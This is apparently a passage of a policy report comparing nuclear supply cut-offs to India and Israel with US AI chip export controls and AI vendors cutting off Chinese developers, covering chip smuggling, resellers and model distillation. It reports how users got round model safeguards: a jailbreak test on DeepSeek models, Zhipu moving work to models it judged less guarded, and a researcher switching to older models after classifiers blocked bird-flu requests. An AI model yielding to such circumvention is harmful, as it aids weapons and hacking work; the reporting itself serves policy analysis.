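The weapons programme suffered much less than the power programme because it did not depend on what the suppliers had cut off. CIRUS kept running until 2010. A reactor of this type makes roughly a gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat, so if CIRUS ran at 40 megawatts for 70 per cent of the time, it produced about 10 kilograms a year, enough for two bombs at 5 kilograms each. Dhruva, which India built during the cut-off, could add about 25 kilograms a year on the same assumptions, so eleven years after the test India had more than tripled its capacity to make plutonium for weapons.

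Outsiders mostly lost the ability to inspect reactors that India built later. The two Rajasthan reactors stayed under IAEA inspection because Canada had made this a condition of supply, as the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974) shows. Reactors that India built for itself came with no such condition. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, Rajasthan-1 served as the model for later reactors outside safeguards. When the United States and other suppliers made an exception for India in 2008, India agreed to open some of its plants to inspection but excluded eight home-built power reactors (Ahmed, *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*, 2017).

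The size of this gap is hard to establish because inspectors do not measure the material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates in *Countries* that India has separated 9.9 tonnes of plutonium from uninspected power reactors, give or take 5.3 tonnes, compared with 0.4 tonnes under IAEA inspection. Most of the uninspected plutonium is not the grade weapon designers prefer, and the panel does not count it as directly available for weapons. Ahmed, who taught defence studies in Islamabad, argues that Pakistan must plan for the possibility that India will use it anyway. He adds that Pakistan has cited India's stocks as a reason for holding up talks on a treaty to end the production of such material.

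India would probably have built many of these plants even if Canada had stayed. Its plan for a largely self-sufficient nuclear industry dates from 1954, and it refused to join the NPT in 1968, six years before anyone cut it off. But a country that can buy reactors has less need to build them, and each foreign reactor would probably have come with inspectors. In *Evolution of the Indian Nuclear Power Program*, Gopalakrishnan (2002) describes the quarter-century after the cutoff as a largely successful effort to get around the embargo.

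Canada's action may have done more good elsewhere. Canada renegotiated its safeguards agreements with South Korea and Argentina, and suspended uranium shipments to Japan and the European Community until they accepted stricter terms. Rydell, a former Senate aide who worked on American non-proliferation law, notes that the demand to inspect all of a buyer's facilities began as one country's policy and became a general rule among suppliers. Canada also lost business because of the policy, including, according to Bratt, a contract for a second Argentine power reactor that went to a West German firm in 1979.

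Suppliers, including Canada, eventually returned and sold uranium to India, even though it had kept its nuclear weapons. Critics of the 2008 deal objected that foreign uranium for India's inspected reactors would free its own limited supply for making plutonium. If they were right, the embargo had constrained India's weapons programme for decades by forcing the country to split that supply between power stations and bombs.

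### Israel's second source of uranium

Uranium was much easier to replace than reactor engineering. France had helped Israel build a reactor at Dimona and supplied its first uranium, but in 1963 the French foreign ministry began to hold back further deliveries. According to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013), French officials wanted Israel to agree to buy only from France, which would give them some control over what happened at Dimona. A French official told American diplomats in January 1964 that the reactor could run for only a few weeks without new fuel.

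Israel had already bought 10 tons of yellowcake, or processed uranium ore, from Argentina in 1962. In November 1963, some months after the French restrictions began, it secretly agreed to buy another 80 to 100 tons, so this deal was not purely a reaction to France. A Canadian intelligence analyst estimated that Dimona would need 16 to 20 tons a year to make plutonium steadily for weapons. By that estimate, the new supply was enough for four to six years. Because Israel had a second seller, the French restrictions could do little more than change where its uranium came from.

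The change also weakened oversight. France required Israel to return the spent fuel and kept careful records of what went in and came out. Argentina asked only for a general promise of peaceful use, with no reports or inspections. A British diplomat concluded that Israel now had "virtually unlimited supplies of uranium free of safeguards" and estimated that it could have the plutonium for a bomb within 20 months.

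France closed off one alternative by buying up uranium from Gabon, its former colony, before Israel could. The United States was too late in Argentina, where it asked for inspection of uranium that had already been sold. The head of Argentina's atomic energy commission would promise safeguards only on future sales. He also argued that restrictions by a few governments would have little effect until the Western suppliers agreed on common rules. A decade later, the United States had that kind of cooperation among suppliers in the case of South Korea.

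British officials considered telling France about the Argentine deal, which the French would have seen as grounds for ending all their aid. They hesitated partly because they doubted this would do more than delay Israel. American scientists kept visiting Dimona until 1969 under a separate agreement with Israel. When they asked about the yellowcake in 1966, their hosts said the question was for "higher officials". As far as the record shows, none of the teams found the underground plant that separated the plutonium.

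### Computers for the French bomb

In the mid-1960s the United States refused to license exports of its most powerful computers, such as Control Data's 6600, to the French atomic energy commission, which wanted them for hydrogen bomb calculations. In 1966 President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a national computer industry. People often cite the plan as proof that export denials create foreign competitors.

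The denial was only part of the reason for the plan. In 1964 the American company General Electric had taken control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, which alarmed French officials for largely commercial reasons. The plan's results also fit that concern better. It created a company, CII, which made medium-sized computers for business, science and government, and one of its first models was an American design built under licence. CII did not produce a substitute for the machine that Washington had refused to sell, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The denial gave the plan's supporters a strong argument, but France would probably have wanted a computer industry even without it.

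### What a delay is worth

A delay of a few years may be worth accepting because a leader may die, a rivalry may cool or money may run out in the meantime. But a partner that has learned to build its own plants no longer needs a supplier's permission, and that independence outlasts the delay.

Suppose that if supply continues, the partner gets the capability now and causes an expected harm of h a year for the next T years. A cut-off delays this by D years, and in each year of delay there is a chance r that the partner abandons the programme. If it carries on, it ends up with a home-built capability outside inspection, which causes k times as much harm a year as the inspected version would have. Total harm with the cut-off is then k × h × (T − D) × (1 − r)^D, and the cut-off helps if

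k < T / [(T − D) × (1 − r)^D].

Over a 30-year period with a 5 per cent chance each year that the partner gives up, a three-year delay, near the upper limit for China, is worth having only if the home-built capability is less than about 30 per cent more harmful per year. A ten-year delay would be worth having even if the harm per year more than doubled. But the cut-off may make the partner more determined. If the partner becomes so determined that it will never give up, the three-year delay is worth having only if yearly harm rises by less than 11 per cent. China probably did become more determined, since it named its bomb after the date of the cut-off.

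Delay can also give other states time to reach agreements. Khrushchev had withheld the model bomb partly to protect the test-ban talks, and in August 1963, 14 months before China's first test, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It is impossible to know whether an earlier Chinese bomb would have stopped the treaty, but it probably wouldn't have made the negotiations easier.

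R. Scott Kemp (Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014) doubts that suppliers can rely on delay at all. He calls it misguided to believe that states outside a few advanced industrial countries need imports to build nuclear weapons. India's record partly supports him, since it built reactors and a plutonium supply under embargo, but it also had a large scientific establishment and a decade of Canadian training. A smaller country with fewer engineers might have taken much longer.

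Home-built capacity is not always permanent either. South Africa enriched the uranium for its bombs in its own plant, but it dismantled the bombs and the plant around 1990, after its government and security concerns had changed. Embargoes can also restrain a programme while they last, as sanctions did in Iraq. But when outsiders stop supplying a programme, they lose their routine means of checking it, which is hard to rebuild. South Africa had to open its sites and records before anyone could confirm what it had done.

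Canada reached the opposite conclusion about Romania. It had sold the communist government two power reactors, which were still unfinished when the regime fell in 1989. Bratt reports that Ottawa thought leaving would increase the danger of proliferation, because Romania would keep the Canadian blueprints and the Soviet Union could no longer keep watch over it. In 1991 Canada lent another C$315 million and arranged for its own engineers to run the first reactor for 18 months. The decision also helped Canadian exporters, who had wanted the contract all along. But Romania had joined the NPT and so already accepted inspection, which India never did.

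## Cutting the supply of AI chips to Chinese developers

The United States restricted AI chip sales to China as a whole, without having caught any particular developer doing hidden work. Much of the hiding began afterwards, as companies looked for ways around the restrictions. The controls are therefore mostly evidence about whether a cutoff delays developers and whether they find substitutes. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is closer to the case of a partner with something to hide. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had approved it as a partner, and American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips ended up in China.

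### From presumed denial to licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licences for advanced AI chips going to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions for China that fell just under the limits. A year later, BIS restricted those versions too, in rules described in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more goods made abroad and added to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

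Policy then became erratic. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration never enforced. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to the affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended the change within two months. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

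Despite these reversals, Morrison Foerster sees a clear tightening of the restrictions since 2022. The restrictions depended on where a company was based, so a Chinese developer could do little to regain access to the chips. In the earlier inequality, p and q were almost equal, so the threat of losing American chips gave Chinese developers little reason to be open about dangerous work.

On 15 January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on licences to sell Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China. BIS had presumed that it would refuse these licences, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it now considers each application on its merits. It still presumes refusal for more advanced chips, and for sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The US government raised tariffs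 on the H200 class of chips at about the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Under the new policy, for each product, the processing power a seller ships to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and the sales must not delay American orders. The buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the seller has to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment.

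The laboratory checks only that the chips perform as the seller described. Nobody tests what the buyer trains on them, and the rule gives American inspectors no right to enter a Chinese data centre. BIS says it will confirm the seller's statements "using any methods it deems appropriate".

If a buyer rents out its chips, one licence condition bars both the buyer and its tenants from passing on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this stops a tenant from publishing its model. The condition does not apply to developers that buy chips for their own use, or to anyone using smuggled chips. Inspectors' access to India's power reactors was similarly limited, since they could enter the two in Rajasthan that Canada had helped to build but not most of those that India built for itself.

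The second rule of 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It took effect on 19 November. The licence requirement applies above a threshold that Morrison Foerster puts at 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles). An Nvidia H200 scores 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 of them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same score, so a foreign data centre renting out such a cluster would be well over the threshold.

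BIS counts networked data centres as one, to stop operators from splitting a large order between sites. A developer could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected companies, which would be awkward for training a large model but would work for running a finished one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, with an exception for American-owned companies.

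A foreign data centre operator that rents chips to Chinese developers can see who they are and roughly how much computing they use, and it can cut off their access. BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could use licences to learn more about this work. But if it refuses most applications, some of the work will probably move to chips inside China that no foreign company can switch off.

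### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) explains that this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was based in China. There were warning signs. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Journalists who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, though the company was by then one of Nvidia's biggest customers in the region.

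The American and Singaporean governments have confirmed that they are investigating Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. It has promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not a charge.

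Singapore's police and customs had opened their own inquiry in February 2025, into possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) confirms that the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Investigators wanted to know whether they had gone on elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, though they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. Their investigation of the company continues. The ministry complains that it repeatedly asked the United States for help getting information from Supermicro, an American server maker, and received little.

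Neither government has said where all the chips went. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request. Grunewald reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there.

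*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a different account of the gap, reported by Bloomberg, in which Nvidia told American officials that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had. That would mean Nvidia had not known how many chips to look for. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited also said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

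The suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled chips therefore rests on a gap in the count and the accounts of unnamed officials and people familiar with a related Chinese company. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Nvidia was a poor choice of inspector because it had a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. The IAEA has its limits as an inspector, but it does not make money from selling reactors.

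It is also unclear when Nvidia cut Megaspeed off. Nvidia dates its ban to June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. In the same month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut the company off and had been told no. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia partner when Stanciuc wrote a year later.

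One possible explanation is that Nvidia's chips often reach customers through companies that build them into servers. A ban by Nvidia works only if those companies apply it too. Nuclear suppliers rarely had this problem when they shipped fuel to a single power station.

Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, which bars it from buying American chips. Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country would keep investigating the company, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

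The effects have spread well beyond Megaspeed. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver existing orders. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans on hold. Companies thinking of diverting chips now have more to fear, but honest companies in the same countries are also losing supply, and they will have less reason to stay honest if that lasts.

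### How much of China's computing is smuggled or rented

Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up inside China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

| What the figure covers | Estimate | Basis |
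|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed chips missing from Nvidia's first audit | About 50,000 | Nvidia's audit, as Grunewald reports it |
| Banned chips that Alice Huang allegedly helped to move into China | About 240,000 | Two people who know her, in a press report that Grunewald cites |
| H200s that have entered China since the US allowed sales in December 2025 | About 40,000 | Grunewald's own estimate |
| All restricted Nvidia chips inside China | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Supply-chain data from Nanos and colleagues |

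The first two rows may overlap. Grunewald's overall estimate includes rented chips that never enter China, but the one by Nanos and colleagues does not.

Nanos and colleagues support their figure with public trade statistics. Taiwan, where most of these servers start out, records exports by the country it ships them to, while China records imports by the country where they were made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. China's figures show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan to China as Taiwan's do.

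This alone proves little, because ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, take the same route. The prices are stronger evidence. Servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, which is far more than an ordinary server costs and more than the average for servers going to the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in this way was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

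The method can't identify which chips were in the servers or who bought them. It also misses chips that took other routes, and Nanos and colleagues believe most chips go through the United States. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its estimate, so outsiders can check only part of it.

Individual cases show that large-scale smuggling is at least plausible. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, with conspiring to divert servers to China (Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

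The number of smuggled chips is still very uncertain. In a 2025 report for CNAS, an American think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive insisted for years that there was no evidence of any smuggling.

If these estimates are even roughly right, China's progress under the controls shows the effect of a cut-off that still lets chips through. A tighter one might slow Chinese developers considerably more. Smuggling is also the worst outcome for a supplier, because developers get the computing power and the supplier can neither see how they use it nor attach conditions.

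### Chinese chips and Chinese training

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese replacement. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's output would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to about 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. Both men were defending the controls, and output in 2026 may have exceeded their expectations. But Huawei would have to exceed McGuire's forecast many times over to replace the chips China can't buy.

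Even the early Ascend chips were only partly Chinese. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend processors for Huawei, which ordered them through other companies. Chinese factories lack the most advanced chip-printing machines, which the United States and its allies also withhold, and they are short of the fast memory that AI chips need. The November rule makes it even harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. Advanced chips are therefore more like the reactor engineering that India lost in 1974, which took many years to replace, than the uranium that Israel bought from another seller.

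Chinese developers have described the shortage as a serious constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release. Founders may have reasons to blame a shortage, but DeepSeek admitted V3.2's weakness in a technical paper meant to show the model at its best.

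The shortage has not stopped Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained V3 on a fairly small cluster by getting more out of each chip. Another Chinese company, Zhipu, announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. Some developers have also copied abilities from American models through distillation. By late 2026 the best Chinese models with open weights were some months behind the best American ones. A tighter cut-off might have widened that gap, but nobody can say by how much, because smuggling, distillation and better methods all narrowed it at once.

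### Denial or dependence

The argument for selling chips to China is that the United States has influence over customers who depend on American chips, and that customers who can't get them will build their own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025, saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Chinese developers who write their programs for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. If they have to use Huawei's chips instead, they will improve Huawei's software and pay for its research. Nvidia has a financial interest in opposing the controls, but they can strengthen Huawei in this way.

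China would have wanted its own chips anyway. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training AI models in 2019. As with France's computer plan in the 1960s, American restrictions strengthened the case for something officials already wanted. The Chinese government also limits dependence on American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for them. If Grunewald's figure of 40,000 H200s is right, the American offer of January 2026 has so far created little new dependence.

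A cut-off speeds up Chinese chip production only if a lack of customers is limiting it. At the moment the main limits seem to be chipmaking machines and memory. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. The argument for selling would be much stronger if Chinese factories had spare capacity and no buyers for their chips, which could happen within a few years.

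In 1975 the United States told South Korea that it could have its reactor loan if it gave up one plant. There is no public sign that it has used its leverage over chips in the same way, by offering them to any Chinese developer in return for letting outsiders test its most dangerous models. The conditions in the January rule come closest, but they mostly concern who may use the chips. A future agreement on AI safety could use China's dependence on these chips, but American policy has changed so often that the Chinese government would have reason to doubt that the chips would keep coming.

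China is very unlikely to give up AI, so in the earlier formula for delay, r, the yearly chance that it abandons the programme, is about zero. Over ten years, a one-year delay from denying chips is then worthwhile only if an independent Chinese capability is less than 11 per cent more harmful per year than one that depends on American chips, which is a demanding test. But in the formula, every year is equally dangerous. With AI, much of the danger depends on whether defenders have better tools than attackers, so a delay that keeps defenders ahead could be worth more than the formula gives.

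On current evidence, the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers more than they have sped up Chinese chipmaking. There is much less evidence about misuse.

### Misuse and open weights

BIS justifies the November rule on the grounds that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The estimates of chips and model quality don't measure whether these harms have become less common. No public count of attacks lets us compare the periods before and after the controls, and attackers don't usually reveal which model they used.

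Chip controls also can't stop a military from using a model that someone else has trained. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Adapting and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch.

Open weights also spread capabilities quickly from China to the rest of the world, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published powerful models that anyone can download. This onward transfer is on a far larger scale than the Khan network's and doesn't require smuggling.

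Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing it in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since then. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so a skilled user could now train some of the missing knowledge back in.

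Nobody outside Moonshot appears to have required this. Officially, the company had no American chip supplier that could demand it. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings indicating that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, American chips helped train a model that anyone can now download, and the January rule's condition on passing on weights never applied to it.

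The chip cut-off may have encouraged Chinese developers to release their models openly. A developer with few chips can't serve millions of foreign users, so it may publish its weights and let other companies run the model. But the evidence doesn't show that Moonshot or DeepSeek would have kept their weights private if they had been free to buy chips. Chinese developers also publish weights to attract users and engineers, and Meta published its models without any chip shortage.

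The safeguards on these models matter as much as their ability. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models with a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre is part of the department that runs the chip controls, so it is hardly neutral, but the gap is very large. A chip shortage probably makes safeguards slightly weaker, because a developer short of computing power may use less of it for safety training and testing.

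Open release also provides the best argument for denying chips to Chinese developers. If they publish most of the strongest open models, slowing them down delays when anyone can download a model with a given hacking ability. If the delay were six months, software companies could use that time to find and fix, with stronger closed models, the weaknesses that the open model would later help attackers exploit. The benefit depends on whether they do so, and it disappears if an American company openly releases an equally capable model first.

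## Withdrawing access to AI models

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can monitor its customers and cut them off at any time, whereas a chip seller usually can't track its chips after delivery. How much a cutoff reduces misuse depends largely on what the customer uses instead.

### What the vendor controls

A vendor can check who its customers are. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale, or of use from a country where it does not sell, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. It also records requests and uses screening programs called classifiers to block requests that look dangerous.

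A vendor can also make its model's answers worse without telling the customer. Anthropic adopted such a policy for Fable 5, its strongest generally available model at the time, covering requests for help with building frontier models. After an outcry, it apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Three months later, American security agencies advised vendors to quietly alter their answers to companies they suspect of copying a model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. Secret limits let the vendor keep seeing the customer's requests, unlike a ban, but a customer that doesn't know about a penalty has no reason to change its behaviour.

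When a vendor cuts off a user, it loses sight of work that few others can see. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of researchers who were using Claude to study and redesign toxins. It had learned from their requests that state programmes supported the work, which could lead to medicines or weapons. It closed the accounts because the users were in countries where it does not sell. It cannot see what they do next unless they return under other names. In a wider search covering 30 days, the company found about 35 research efforts linked to the institutions of hostile states, most of them ordinary civilian science.

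### The next-best supplier

Suppose a user could do harm u with a vendor's model over some period, and the vendor has a chance s of noticing and stopping it in time. Expected harm is then u × (1 − s). If the vendor refuses to serve the user, the user spends a fraction d of the period finding a replacement. The replacement allows harm at a rate of r over a full period, and its supplier has a chance t of stopping it. Refusal reduces expected harm if

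(1 − d) × r × (1 − t) < u × (1 − s).

With invented figures of u = 10 and s = 0.4, continuing to serve the user gives an expected harm of 6. If the user can quickly find a replacement (d = 0.1) that is nearly as good (r = 8) and has no oversight (t = 0), refusal raises the expected harm to 7.2. Refusal would lower it if the replacement were weaker (r = 6 gives 5.4), took longer to arrange (d = 0.3 gives 5.6), or came from a supplier that monitored users as effectively as the first (t = 0.4 gives 4.3).

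Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a researcher outside the United States who used Claude for work on bird flu. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of request, so the researcher used two older, weaker models. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. The older models were a much worse substitute, so blocking the request on the stronger ones probably reduced the danger.

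The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had better alternatives. It wanted to copy an American model's hacking skills and first tried Anthropic's Fable. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff moved most of the work to another American company's best model and used Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

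### The ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it does not offer Claude. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel Chinese-controlled companies to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operate. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes this as the first public ban of its kind by a major American AI company, at a possible cost of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

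Like the chip controls, the ban depends on ownership. A Chinese company that opened its laboratories to inspectors still could not buy access to Claude.

In July 2026 Anthropic moved to close the remaining gaps in its ban, after Chinese companies had kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries and employees' personal subscriptions. It also described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies outside China, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). If that is right, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary can switch to another leading American model and lose only whatever advantage Claude has over that model.

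Other Chinese users buy Claude from resellers, which hold accounts abroad and pass requests along. The Korean column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that thousands or tens of thousands of businesses do this. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants were resellers. The columnist discloses that he helps MiniMax, one of the accused developers, sell in South Korea.

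Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese policy at Oxford, found Claude selling in China for as little as 10 per cent of the official price, although bans usually make products more expensive. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use fraudulent accounts and partly because some secretly substitute a cheaper model. Researchers at CISPA, a German computer security centre, audited 17 resellers and found that a service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 on a medical test on which the real model scored nearly 84. Someone who depends on a reseller may therefore have a much weaker tool than they think.

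Qian also found that nobody runs the whole trade. Separate businesses supply the accounts, the connections and the customers, so when Anthropic closes an account, another can take its place within a day. Resale also hides the user from the AI developer. Anthropic traced one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

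### Distillation after the bans

Chinese developers kept training their models on Claude's answers after the ownership ban. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed campaigns that included about 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. In September it attributed further campaigns to seven developers, and most of the new exchange counts were much higher.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts, where published |
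|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not published |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |
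| SenseTime and MiniMax | Not published | Not published | Not published |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February count. Better detection may explain part of such increases. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to American senators, accused Alibaba of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June through 25,000 fake accounts. The September count was at least 122 million higher. Even at Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million a day, the extra exchanges would have taken about 41 days, and the letter became public only 37 days before the end of July, so Anthropic had probably missed much of the earlier traffic.

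Bans alone seem to have achieved little. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Changing what Claude outputs appears to have worked better. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and newer restrictions make the hidden reasoning harder to extract. In October Anthropic reported that its safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Anthropic's classifiers may block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. These early results come from the company that designed the measures, and the distillers had had little time to adapt.

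The US government has made accusations similar to Anthropic's. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on a large scale since late 2024. In their advisory, which covers Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing of directing them.

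The Next Web reported that none of the six companies replied to requests for comment. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had also not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published by the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, argued that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly.

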